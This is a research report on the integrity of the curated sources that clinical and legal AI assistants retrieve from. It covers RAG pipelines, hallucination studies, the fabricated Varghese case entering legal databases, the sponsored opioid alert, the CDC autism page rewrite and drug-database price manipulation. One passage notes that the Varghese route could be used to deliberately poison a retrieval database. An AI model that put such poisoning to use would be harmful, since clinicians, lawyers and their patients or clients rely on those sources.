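# Integrity of the curated knowledge bases behind clinical and legal AI assistants

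## What clinical and legal assistants retrieve, and what can go wrong with it

Clinical and legal AI assistants answer professional questions in ordinary language and cite documents in support. A doctor might ask one how to adjust a drug for a patient with failing kidneys, and a lawyer might ask whether a court still follows a ten-year-old ruling. A language model, which is software that produces text from patterns it learned in training, writes the answer. On its own, such a model is an unreliable reference. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of legal research tools, cites earlier work in which general-purpose models gave false answers to 58% to 82% of legal questions.

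Developers connect the model to a knowledge base, a collection of documents that the assistant searches for material to use in its answers. Much of this material is curated, meaning that an editor, publisher or public body selects and maintains it, which nobody does for the open web. Anyone who relies on the assistant's answers also relies on the collection and on everyone who can change it.

### From a document to an answer

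The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system first fetches passages relevant to a question and a language model then writes an answer from them. Magesh and colleagues compare the difference to an open-book and a closed-book setting. Asked for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, a model without a library has only what it retains from training. A RAG system looks the case up in a database and gives the record to the model along with the question. The document has already come some way by then:

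1. An author or institution issues it. A court publishes a decision, a medical society a guideline, a journal a paper.
2. The keeper of the knowledge base obtains a copy, under a licence or from public records, and often adds a summary or a warning flag of its own.
3. Software splits the copy into passages short enough for the model to use.
4. Software builds an index, the searchable copy that the assistant queries. Many indexes store each passage with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
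5. When a question arrives, a retriever selects passages, often by how closely they resemble the question.
6. The language model receives the question and the passages together and writes the answer, usually with links to the sources.

Copying, splitting and indexing each create another version of the text. If the publisher corrects the original, the assistant's answers won't reflect the correction until someone repeats those steps, and a change to the index does not alter the publisher's original. Users see little of this process. The three legal tools that Magesh and colleagues studied listed the documents they had retrieved, but not the exact passages the model received.

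### What the assistants draw on

OpenEvidence, a medical search service that is free to verified US clinicians, has built its library through agreements with publishers and medical organisations. OpenEvidence (2025) announced that the NEJM Group would supply everything published since 1990 in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and four sister titles. *Wiley and OpenEvidence Partner to Deliver Trusted Research to Physicians* (March 2026) announced an agreement covering over 400 journals and books as well as the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. (A systematic review collects and combines all research on a question by a stated method, and guideline panels worldwide use Cochrane's.) Springer Nature joined in August, according to *Springer Nature and OpenEvidence announce agreement to maximise exposure of trusted findings* (2026), which also mentions agreements with the JAMA Network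 and several specialist societies. OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, said in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* that the company had digitised the cancer treatment algorithms of the NCCN, an alliance of US cancer centres, and was adding Memorial Sloan Kettering's own knowledge base.

The Wiley release gives the founders' motto as "gold in, gold out" and describes models trained on the medical literature as well as answers grounded in it. The training matters for corrections because a paper used in it can still influence answers after someone deletes that paper from the index.

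Wolters Kluwer (2025), which owns the UpToDate clinical reference, says UpToDate Expert AI draws solely on the company's own content. About 7,600 clinicians write and review that content, and more than 50 in-house physician editors help keep it current, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market*. In November 2025, Wolters Kluwer added about 3,000 drug topics from Lexidrug, its maintained reference on drug doses, interactions and related information.

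Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis are the dominant providers in American law. Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal features* says the company's assistant draws on Westlaw, its database of court decisions and statutes; Practical Law, a set of guides by its own lawyers; and the customer's documents. The assistant's Deep Research function, introduced in August 2025, now searches Westlaw and Practical Law in parallel, according to Thomson Reuters (2026). For the rival product, Lexis+ with Protégé, LexisNexis' *Legal AI for research and legal strategy* advertises a collection of more than 200 billion documents, with analysis from over 5,500 authors, and also lists the customer's own files and "reputable web sources". LawSites' *LexisNexis Unveils the Next Generation of Its Protégé General AI* (2025) describes separate software agents in Protégé General AI for LexisNexis content, the open web and customer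 documents. One answer can therefore combine an edited court decision, a web page and a memo from a law firm's shared drive, which have been checked to very different degrees.

### Intact and true are different properties

An entry has integrity if it matches what its proper author issued and shows its current status. Integrity is separate from accuracy, which is whether what the entry says is true. Provenance is the record of where an entry came from, who changed it and when. Write access is the ability to add, change or delete an entry, either directly or by supplying material that others copy into the knowledge base.

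Suppose a cardiology society issues a guideline recommending a drug, with a valid digital signature showing that the society issued the file and that nobody has changed it since. If the recommendation rests on a trial whose lead investigator invented the patients, the guideline is wrong even though the file is intact. Its provenance record, which names the committee and the date, may also have no errors. An intruder who corrected a misprinted dose would make the entry more accurate, but the entry would still lose its integrity.

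An unaltered entry can be wrong even when no fraud is involved. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months on each annual comparison of the states' unemployment insurance laws. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) used a retrieval tool from Stanford to compare that document with the statutes themselves, and confirmed 135 findings that the federal lawyers had missed. An assistant that retrieved the comparison would pass these gaps on to the user, and no integrity check could find them, because the document is genuine and unaltered.

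### Three ways an entry can fail

Someone can add a false entry. This happened at the two large legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, in June 2023. Lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* had cited decisions that did not exist, and the judge attached a copy of one, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", to the sanctions order, with a watermark forbidding anyone to cite it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that both databases at first included the full text of the invented case and hyperlinked the citations inside it. The librarian who recounts this was checking both sites that night and wrote to contacts at the databases the next morning. Within days the publishers had replaced the text with an image. A false case in an obscure contract dispute would probably not have been watched so closely.

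Someone can alter a true entry. For example, a drug reference might list the level of kidney function below which prescribers should halve a dose. If someone changes that level by ten units, the sentence still reads well and the citation still leads to a real study. A pharmacist who knew the old figure might notice, but most readers look up such a figure because they do not know it.

An entry can also stay in a knowledge base after its curator should have removed or marked it. Journals retract papers, formally telling readers not to rely on them, and higher courts overrule earlier decisions. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) put five questions about each of 15 retracted papers to nine free AI tools between June and September 2025. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. None of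 the three tools built for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did so for any paper. The team analysed OpenEvidence separately because it covers only health care, and found it strong on topic overviews but weak at identifying retractions. The results do not show whether the retraction notices were missing from a tool's index or the model had them and left them out. The scoring was also strict, with words like "controversial" counted as wrong.

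Withdrawn text is seldom deleted. Afane and colleagues note that Michigan's code still contains a formula for benefit years that began before October 2000. There is good reason to keep it, as a record of what the law was. The problem arises when such text reaches a reader without the label that marks it as withdrawn.

### Errors over sound sources

An assistant can also give a false answer even when every document behind it is genuine and current. This is usually called hallucination, and researchers have studied it far more than faults in the collections. Magesh and colleagues assembled 202 legal questions and registered them before testing, so that they could not pick questions to suit the outcome. Between March and May 2024, they ran the questions on Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it said something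 false or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, and Westlaw's had the highest rate. Lexis+ AI gave accurate, properly supported answers to 65%.

An assistant can give a wrong answer even when its sources are correct. Ask Practical Law AI answered that the "undue burden" test still governed state abortion rules, and cited three articles. All three reported that the Supreme Court had overturned the decisions behind the test, and one mentioned this in its title. Faulty reasoning of this kind contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations, while poor retrieval contributed to 47% of those from Lexis+ AI (a single error could have several causes).

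Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions on purpose and do not offer these rates as an estimate for everyday use. According to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), Thomson Reuters said that its internal tests had found fewer errors. The study also tested earlier versions of the tools, before Protégé came out in January 2025 and the current CoCounsel that August.

Newer measurements exist, but none repeats the 2024 test on the current products. Afane and colleagues put 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance to the fifty-state survey functions of the two commercial platforms. Westlaw's function answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI's answered 64%, while answering yes to every question would have scored 50%. This task is narrower and more unusual than general research, so the results do not show whether the products have improved or worsened. The answer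 key was the Labor Department's comparison, which has gaps, and the team corrected for them only when scoring the Stanford tool. When the team checked the Westlaw function's 47 apparent false positives on three questions, 5 proved to be right, so its accuracy would probably still be low after a full correction.

In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) compared eight research systems on European data protection law and a French-language civil code. The best system made at least one unsupported or contradicted claim in 20% of its answers on data protection and 8% on the civil code; the worst did so in nearly half. With the same documents, the same questions and GPT-5 writing the answers, changing the retriever raised the share of flawed answers on data protection from 20% to 36%.

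Courts are seeing such errors from commercial tools as well. In April 2026, a federal appeals court in *United States v. Farris* faulted a lawyer for a brief prepared with CoCounsel, which cited real authorities but included some false quotations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026, though the count covers all kinds of AI tools.

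Courts tell lawyers to open the cited source and read it. That would have exposed the false quotations in *Farris*, but it would not expose a false source, because the lawyer would open the same corrupted entry and find that it matches the answer. Makers' tests can have the same weakness. Wolters Kluwer says that the most important quality in a clinical assistant is consistent faithfulness to trusted medical knowledge, but an assistant that repeated an altered dose would score well on faithfulness. The company also has physicians review the output, and a specialist might catch a dose that looked wrong, but a small, plausible change would have a fair chance of passing both checks. Magesh and colleagues point out that evaluations of general-purpose RAG systems often assume that every retrievable document is true. Published error rates are therefore almost no guide to how often the documents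 themselves are wrong.

### Who can write

Most entries come from authorised, honest people, such as UpToDate's clinicians, the 650 or more lawyers who edit Practical Law, and judges writing opinions. They make mistakes, as the Labor Department's lawyers did, but have no reason to defend a mistake once someone points it out.

Other authorised writers stand to gain from what the entry says. For example, a guideline author who takes fees from a drug's maker might word the recommendation for that drug a little more favourably than the trials justify. The entry would still come from an authorised person through the proper channel, and nobody would have tampered with it. Only someone who reassessed the evidence or knew about the fees would have reason to question it.

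Outsiders have no account on the publisher's systems, but the curators copy in material that outsiders submit elsewhere. The Varghese case went from a chatbot to a lawyer's filing, then to a judge's appendix, and then into two databases, though nobody involved was trying to corrupt a database. Someone who wanted to corrupt one could use the same route. Deliberately planting false material in data that an AI system learns from or retrieves is called poisoning, and it doesn't have to involve a break-in.

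Intruders, who have no permissions, might get into a publisher's editing system or into the assistant's index, which another company may run. Signatures and file comparisons work best against this group, because an intruder's change makes the file differ from what the author issued. A signature would not catch a guideline author who takes fees from a drug company, because that author would sign the file with a valid key.

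## Who can write clinical guidelines and decision-support rules

The guideline author who takes a drug maker's fees is one of many people with permission to shape medical advice before an assistant retrieves it. In March 2016, for instance, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, advised doctors who start opioids for chronic pain to choose immediate-release drugs. Extended-release opioids deliver a larger amount slowly over many hours, and they carry a greater risk of overdose and death. Several groups of people handle advice of this kind on its way from research to a doctor's screen. Practice varies between organisations, but the usual arrangement looks like this:

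| Stage | Who can change the text | Who must approve it | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial report | The investigators, and the journal's editors before publication | The journal's editor, after outside experts review it | The paper, any entry in a trial registry, and later correction or retraction notices |
| Systematic review | The review's authors | The journal's editors | The search method, a list of the studies included and often a protocol written in advance |
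| Guideline | Panel members and the staff who draft for them | The society or agency that issues it | Evidence tables, declared interests and, at some bodies, comments on the draft with replies |
| Summary service or repository | The service's own writers and editors | Its senior editors | Usually a date of last update; readers seldom see earlier wordings |
| Hospital or clinic software | The vendor's staff, or hospital staff who adapt the rules | The vendor's clinical lead or a hospital committee | An internal change log, which doctors rarely see |

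People at each stage mostly accept the previous stage's published text as correct. If a review includes a fabricated trial, the error carries over into work based on that review, and some guidelines still rely on trials that journals have since retracted.

The guideline panel has the most room for judgement. Its members decide whether the evidence supports "should prescribe" or only "may consider", and two honest panels can read the same trials differently. Conflict-of-interest policies therefore focus on who sits on the panel. The 2011 standards from the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, call for a chair without conflicts and for conflicted members to be a minority. They also call for funders to have no part in the drafting and for the panel to keep a written record of why it accepted or rejected reviewers' comments. In 2020 Cochrane tightened its rule for systematic reviews, requiring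 at least two-thirds of a review's authors, including the first and last named, to have no relevant financial conflicts. NICE, which writes guidelines for the National Health Service in England, publishes its committee members' declared interests, the comments it receives on drafts, and its replies.

These conflict-of-interest policies depend heavily on what people declare. In the United States, anyone can compare a doctor's declaration with Open Payments, a federal database of payments from drug and device companies. Still, a panel that follows every rule can include a minority of members with conflicts of interest who join the discussion and vote.

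The policies also cover much less of what happens after publication. An editor at a summary service condenses the guideline, and a software vendor reduces it further to a trigger and a menu. Conditions such as "only if the expected benefits outweigh the risks" are hard to fit into a menu, so they are the most likely to be lost. Comparing the files won't reveal this, because nobody expects the menu to match the guideline word for word.

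### The alert that an opioid maker paid for

Practice Fusion gave doctors free health-record software and earned money partly from drug companies. Tens of thousands of US practitioners used the software. One of the company's paid products was the clinical decision support alert, a message that appears while a doctor has a patient's record open and suggests a test, form or treatment. In January 2020, Practice Fusion admitted that it had taken a kickback to build an alert that would increase prescriptions of extended-release opioids. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which the company agreed not to contest, describes the arrangement and identifies the buyer only as "Pharma Co. X".

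When talks began in autumn 2013, the two companies discussed software that would screen patients for a history of substance abuse before long-term opioid treatment, but they did not pursue it. In March 2015, a Practice Fusion salesperson told colleagues that average doses of the buyer's leading opioid were falling because doctors had become hesitant about high doses. Practice Fusion's pitch later that month identified two groups of patients to target, those who had never taken opioids and those on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous and earned the buyer less profit.

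By April, an account manager at Practice Fusion estimated that the buyer would gain 2,777 additional patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in additional opioid revenue. The manager told colleagues to leave the return on investment out of the written proposal and explain it to the client verbally instead. Practice Fusion also included a research study in the proposal, partly to make the deal look like a medical project. After a meeting, one employee wrote that the buyer's product managers did not care about the study and that "this was all about marketing".

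The contract took effect on 1 March 2016. The drug maker agreed to pay $959,700, with $815,100 for work on the alert and the rest for an analysis of past data. In the contract, both sides promised to follow national evidence-based guidelines and not to encourage use of the drug maker's products. But notes from their first design call defined success as increased prescriptions for the drug maker's products, with the qualifier "APPROPRIATELY".

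Practice Fusion's clinical staff drafted the alert, and marketing and sales people edited it. In January 2016, the drug maker's director of electronic marketing proposed a box for doctors to tick when they started a patient on an extended-release opioid. Days later, the account manager sent back a draft that listed these drugs as a treatment option. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer approved the change. Neither the account manager nor the chief medical officer had experience treating pain with these drugs.

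The CDC published its opioid guideline two weeks after the contract took effect. People designing the alert at both companies, including the chief medical officer, read it but did not use its recommendations. In April, the drug maker asked for a menu of the treatments in a *New England Journal of Medicine* article, plus opioids. The article came with a warning that it was not clinical instruction for treating chronic pain. It listed extended-release formulations among the risk factors for overdose and addiction. It also listed precautions, such as urine tests and questionnaires about substance use, which the companies left out when they used its treatments.

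The finished product went live on 6 July 2016 and had three parts:

- One alert encouraged the doctor to record a pain score.
- Another suggested a questionnaire about the pain's severity and effects. It appeared if the patient had scored 4 or more out of 10 at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain.
- A third told the doctor to create a follow-up plan. It appeared after two scores of 4 or more within four months, or once a patient with chronic pain had completed the questionnaire.

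For the plan, the doctor chose from a drop-down menu of nine entries in alphabetical order. "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)" came sixth, after physical therapy and other non-drug treatments and before "Pain resolved". Every treatment on the menu suits some patients, so nothing on it was false, but it left out the CDC's advice to prefer non-opioid treatments, to start with immediate-release drugs when opioids are necessary, and to reserve extended-release ones for severe, continuous pain in patients who have taken immediate-release opioids daily for at least a week. The doctor could see the same menu for a patient with two unrelated bouts of moderate pain in three months as for one with severe chronic pain.

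By the end of November 2016, the alert had appeared during 21 million visits, involving 7.5 million patients and 97,000 practitioners. In a December presentation, Practice Fusion told the buyer that prescribing had shifted generally from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. The presentation also showed that extended-release opioids were the least effective of the treatments compared, with only 39% of patients on them reporting less pain. A lawyer for the drug maker pointed out that the alert had not had proper legal review and considered pausing it, but the companies kept it running. The materials Practice Fusion then supplied for the review did not explain the programme's purpose.

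The alert stayed on the platform until spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. Practitioners who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. That comparison alone is weak evidence that the alert caused the difference, because doctors who see more patients in pain would both receive more alerts and prescribe more opioids. But Practice Fusion conceded that the alert led to additional prescriptions. The statement does not say how many there were or how many patients were harmed.

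According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, Practice Fusion agreed to pay just over $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and about $118.6 million in civil settlements. The civil settlements also covered 13 other sponsored alerts and a claim that the company had obtained government certification for its software by misrepresenting what it could do. The government alleged that drug companies helped select the guidelines behind sponsored alerts and set the criteria for when the alerts appeared, and that in some cases they drafted the wording. Practice Fusion admitted the opioid scheme, but the other claims remain allegations.

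Access controls would not have stopped any of this, because everyone who edited the alert had permission or worked through someone who did. A change log would have accurately recorded the chief medical officer's approval. A digital signature on the finished alert would have been valid, and comparing the live version with the approved one would have shown no difference.

Someone comparing the menu with the CDC guideline could have found the problem in a few minutes. Doctors would have had more reason to check if they had known who paid for the messages, but the companies had planned them as unbranded clinical advice. The settlement requires an independent organisation to review and approve the content of any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion can use it. This requirement binds only Practice Fusion and applies only to alerts that the company identifies as sponsored.

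### When the owner rewrites the page

Practice Fusion's deal depended on doctors not knowing about it, but the CDC's change to its web page on autism and vaccines was public from the day it appeared, 19 November 2025. An August 2025 copy of the page, *Autism and Vaccines*, lists as key points that studies have shown no link between vaccines and autism, and that researchers have found none for any vaccine ingredient. The later version begins by describing the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" as "not an evidence-based claim", on the ground that studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism.

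The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", is still on the page with an asterisk, and a footnote explains that it remains because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. If the heading and footnote are separated when the page is split for retrieval, an assistant could fetch an official-looking statement that the rest of the page disputes.

Swenson's (2025) *Kennedy admits that he personally ordered CDC to update website on vaccines* reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, told the *New York Times* he had personally ordered the change. In CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*, CDC officials said that political appointees at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the CDC's parent department, devised the text and instructed an employee in the acting CDC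 director's office to post it. Previous changes had gone through specialists at two CDC centres, one for developmental disabilities and one for immunisation.

The CDC's stated legal reason is the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality, objectivity, utility and integrity of the information they publish. It also argues that the old statement went further than the research. For vaccines given in the first year of life, the agency relies on expert reviews. The Institute of Medicine concluded in 2012 that the evidence was inadequate to accept or reject a causal link between autism and vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and a federal review in 2021 found no new studies on the question. The CDC accepts that reviews found, with a high strength of evidence, no association between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, but it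 objects that the studies reviewed were observational and could have missed vulnerable subgroups. It also wants more research on the aluminium in some infant vaccines, while acknowledging that correlation does not prove causation.

HHS's communications director, Andrew Nixon, called the new page a "common-sense update" in line with transparency and high scientific standards. Nixon also said health agencies had ignored or dismissed some research suggesting possible biological mechanisms.

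Medical bodies rejected the change. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, said in Michigan Public's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) that independent researchers had conducted more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, involving over 5.6 million people in seven countries, and that the conclusion was clear. The Autism Science Foundation said scientists had studied no environmental factor more closely than vaccines as a potential cause of autism. AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC’s Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025), a joint statement by national disability groups, called the new claim false. Other critics said the page exploited the scientific method's inability to prove a negative.

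Much of the disagreement is about what a health agency may say when research cannot fully rule out a possibility. No study can rule out an effect of any size in every subgroup of children. An agency that consistently required such proof could hardly say that any medicine does not cause any particular condition. The CDC is right that the reviews found too little research on some individual infant vaccines, but "inadequate to accept or reject" is not evidence of a link. The old page also cited a 2013 CDC study relevant to this gap, which the new page does not mention. In that study, children with and without autism had received the same total amount of antigens, the substances in vaccines that provoke an immune response, during their first two years.

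Kennedy acknowledged that there are studies showing no link between autism and the MMR vaccine or thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, but said vaccine safety science still had gaps. By August 2026, his own research effort had not produced evidence of a link, according to *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026).

Outsiders can ask the CDC to correct information under its quality guidelines, and a request from Larson challenges the new page claim by claim. The process can be slow. In a letter of 15 May 2026, the CDC (2026) told another requester, who had written on 23 November 2025, that it was still reviewing the matter. Its goal is to respond within 60 days, and 173 had passed. (The letter does not identify the page in question.)

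The CDC had edited the vaccine page again by 24 July 2026. Funk (2026) reported in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* that Senator Bill Cassidy, whose agreement with Kennedy had kept the old heading in place, would now support the nominee for CDC director. The page still describes the claim that vaccines do not cause autism as not evidence-based.

A curator who copies this page into a knowledge base cannot treat the November change as tampering. The White House budget office's 2002 guidelines under the Data Quality Act define integrity as protection from unauthorised access or revision. Kennedy oversees the agency, which published the new text on its own website, although the usual specialists had no part in it. Software that compares versions would detect the change immediately but could not determine whether the curator should accept it.

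A curator who accepts every update automatically takes whatever the owner publishes next. Freezing the old copy avoids that but misses genuine corrections, such as a new warning about a side effect. A curator could have a specialist review changes to important pages before they reach the index, but this takes time, makes the curator partly responsible for the content, and requires somebody to decide which pages are important. The autism page drew national coverage within a day. If an owner quietly changed the recommended interval between two doses on a less prominent page, a reviewer would probably be the only person outside the agency to look at the change.

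### What assistants did with the new page

There is little evidence so far. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, October 2026) describes an informal test by a behavioural economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania. ChatGPT strongly recommended the measles vaccine, cited the CDC's two-dose schedule and answered that the best available evidence shows the vaccine does not cause autism. When the testers asked for help refusing vaccination, it offered no arguments and suggested bringing the child's medical history to the doctor.

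Almost a year later, the changed page had not reversed ChatGPT's answer, and the test cannot show why. The model might never have fetched the page, might have given more weight to other sources, or might have answered from training data that predates the change. The question about autism in the published list was also general, and the testers did not ask ChatGPT to summarise the CDC's current position.

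Restricting an assistant to official sources keeps out anonymous web pages, but it also removes the independent studies and medical societies that could contradict an official page. On 29 September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as answering "only from official government sources". Its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC, according to Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. Gounder, a doctor and medical correspondent, asked it 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects and found both correct and incorrect answers.

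Neither test covered an assistant built for clinicians. UpToDate Expert AI is partly protected because a change in the CDC's position reaches it only if Wolters Kluwer's writers adopt it. They could reject a bad change, but they could also be slow to adopt a good one.

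## Who can write drug references

Wolters Kluwer's writers also control much of the dosing information that UpToDate Expert AI can give doctors, because the assistant draws on Lexidrug, the company's drug reference, or compendium. Lexidrug's editors read trials and guidelines, and also rely on each drug's label. In the United States, the manufacturer writes the first draft of the label, which includes many pages of instructions for doctors and pharmacists as well as the text on the box.

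### From the manufacturer to the hospital

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thoroughly reviews the label of a new drug. The company submits a draft label along with its trial data. According to the FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions about Labeling for Prescription Medicines*, the reviewers typically include specialists in the disease, pharmacologists, statisticians and experts in preventing medication errors. The FDA and the company usually edit the draft over several rounds, and the FDA will not approve the drug until they agree on the text.

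After approval, the label exists in two official-looking copies. The FDA posts the agreed text on its site, Drugs@FDA. Within 14 days, the company submits a structured file, with tagged sections that let software pick out the dosing instructions or the interactions. This file supplies DailyMed, a public website where developers can download labels in bulk.

Nobody has to compare the two copies before the second one appears. The National Library of Medicine runs DailyMed, and its *DailyMed Overview* warns that the library does not review the files before publication, that the FDA may not have verified them, and that they may differ from the approved text. The FDA puts a similar disclaimer on its own online label repository. If a manufacturer's employee typed 50 mg instead of 15 mg in the structured file, DailyMed could show the wrong dose while Drugs@FDA showed the right one.

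A difference between the copies is not always a mistake, because companies may make some changes before the FDA has approved them. The federal regulation, which is online as eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, has different rules for different label changes:

- Most changes need the FDA's approval first. They include a new use, a higher maximum dose and a weaker warning.
- If a company has new information, it can add or strengthen a warning, or a dosing instruction meant to make the drug safer, as soon as the FDA receives its application. The FDA can still reject the change later.
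- Editorial changes, such as a corrected typing error, only have to appear in the company's next annual report.

These rules make it easy to add caution and hard to remove it. That is sensible for most drugs, although cutting a dose without justification can also hurt patients by leaving an infection or a blood clot undertreated. The company initially decides which rule applies. If it passed off a changed dose as an editorial correction, it would break the law, but the FDA would not see the change before doctors did.

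Nearly all changes to the summary at the top of a label, known as Highlights, need advance approval, a stricter rule than the one for the full text. The full text can therefore contain a new warning that the summary still lacks. An assistant that retrieved only the summary would miss the warning, even though the label was genuine.

Labels for the same drug also differ between manufacturers. Pharmacy Times' *Generic Drug Labels Frequently Differ from Branded Equivalents* (2013) describes a review of 9,105 online labels. Of the 1,040 drugs with more than one manufacturer, 68% had differences between the side effects listed on the generic and brand-name labels, although the FDA requires the labels to match. Slow updating is a likelier explanation than tampering, but mismatches are so common that finding another would give someone little reason for suspicion.

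Compendium publishers such as First Databank, Medi-Span and Micromedex turn this prose into data. A sentence about bleeding risk might become a pair of drug codes with a severity of "major" and the instruction "avoid". Editors also add information the label lacks, such as doses for uses the FDA has not approved. Wolters Kluwer says its experts continually check journals, regulators, professional societies and manufacturers' labelling for changes, and it invites users to report problems through a feedback link.

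The FDA does not approve these entries, so most of the safeguards come from the publishers. Merative's *Micromedex Conflict of Interest Policy* (2025) requires outside advisers to declare their financial interests when they start and every year afterwards, and the company disqualifies anyone who refuses. Elsevier, which publishes another drug database, states in *What is Elsevier's policy for off-label drug data?* that its drug editors have no significant financial ties to industry. Such policies reduce the temptation to favour a manufacturer, but what an editor can publish still depends on whether a second person has to approve each entry.

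A hospital then loads the compendium into its prescribing software, and its pharmacists adjust the settings. They might stop moderate interaction warnings from interrupting doctors, or set a lower maximum dose for the children's ward. They have good reason to cut the number of warnings. Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, cite earlier research in which clinicians typically ignored 90% to 95% of interaction alerts. Fung, Kapusnik-Uner and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of three commercial knowledge bases for detection of drug-drug interactions*, applied three compendia to the same set of prescriptions. Per 1,000 prescriptions, First Databank would have produced 25 alerts, Multum 84 and Micromedex 145.

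Hospitals commonly ask a committee of doctors and pharmacists to approve important changes, but a pharmacist or software analyst with administrator rights may be able to make one alone. The publisher would not notice, because the hospital's settings override the compendium without changing the publisher's file. An assistant that reads the compendium directly would also miss the change, so it could warn about a drug combination that the hospital's software no longer flags, or quote a higher maximum dose than the hospital now allows.

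### The markup that rose from 20% to 25%

A lawsuit over First Databank's prices shows how long a small change in a trusted drug database can last. The database listed an "average wholesale price" for each drug, which insurers and the government used to decide how much to pay pharmacies. First Databank usually calculated this price by multiplying the manufacturer's list price to wholesalers by a fixed number, not by averaging what anyone paid. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit wrote in *National Association of Chain Drug Stores v. New England Carpenters Health Benefits* (2009) that the most common multipliers were 1.20 and 1.25.

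Suppose a pharmacy buys a drug at a list price of $100. With a multiplier of 1.20, the published price is $120. Insurers typically paid about 15% less than the published price, so the pharmacy would get $102 and keep $2, plus a dispensing fee. With a multiplier of 1.25, the published price would be $125, and the pharmacy would get $106.25 and keep $6.25. Raising the published price by about 4% therefore more than triples the pharmacy's margin.

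The plaintiffs, mostly union health funds, alleged that First Databank and McKesson, a large drug wholesaler, secretly agreed to make this change for over 400 brand-name drugs, including Lipitor and Prozac. The trial judge, Saris (2009), summarised the alleged scheme in *New England Carpenters Health Benefits Fund v. First Databank, Inc*. McKesson sent First Databank the higher markups, and First Databank published the resulting prices while falsely telling customers that it surveyed wholesalers. To hide the pattern, the companies raised a drug's markup only when its manufacturer was announcing another price change. McKesson wanted to give bigger margins to important customers, such as the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, and to its own pharmacy businesses.

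The federal government dated the inflated markups from 1 August 2001 to 31 March 2005, according to Reuters' *McKesson pays $190 million in US drug pricing accord*. The plaintiffs said the scheme ended on 15 March 2005, when First Databank told its customers that it would no longer survey wholesalers. The higher markups remained after that, and the court set 26 September 2009 as the date for First Databank to return them to 1.20, eight years after the first changes.

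The new figures looked normal because thousands of other products in the database already had markups above 1.20. An early version of the settlement would have lowered the prices of more than 8,000 product codes, but Saris rejected it, partly because there was evidence of fraud for only 1,442 of them. A reviewer would have judged 1.25 a reasonable multiplier. To see the problem, the reviewer would have needed each drug's old multiplier and some evidence of whether wholesalers had really changed their prices.

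Checking a second database would not have helped much. Medi-Span had merged with First Databank in 1998, and when the Federal Trade Commission made them separate in 2001, it required First Databank to keep supplying Medi-Span with price data for several years. Medi-Span published the same prices, so a customer who compared the two databases would have found that they agreed. The plaintiffs accused Medi-Span only of negligence, partly for continuing to publish inflated prices after the data supply ended.

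Pharmacies were well placed to notice because their margins had grown, but Saris observed that none protested. A whistleblower filed a suit in 2005 that the Justice Department later joined, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *McKesson agrees to $190-million settlement with DoJ over Medicaid drug overpayments* (2012). The health funds sued in June 2005.

First Databank paid $2.1 million to settle the health funds' case and Medi-Span paid $600,000. Saris accepted these small sums because First Databank had little money, remarking that "you can't get blood from a stone". She approved McKesson's much larger settlement of $350 million in August 2009, in *Memorandum and Order Approving Class Settlement and Awarding Attorney's Fees and Expenses*. In 2012 McKesson paid the federal government $187 million plus interest over Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes.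 It also settled with states for $151 million, according to Pink Sheet's *McKesson Closer To Resolving Multi-Year AWP Legal Saga With $190M Federal Settlement*. In total, the three companies paid nearly $700 million.

Neither of the main defendants admitted the scheme. McKesson accepted no liability in the federal settlement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *McKesson Corp. Pays U.S. More Than $190 Million to Resolve False Claims*. First Databank denied wrongdoing when it agreed to an earlier, smaller payment, Drug Store News reported in *First DataBank settles lawsuit for $1 million*. The settlements ended these claims without a trial verdict. But Saris, who had seen the documents, wrote that they strongly supported a finding of liability against both companies.

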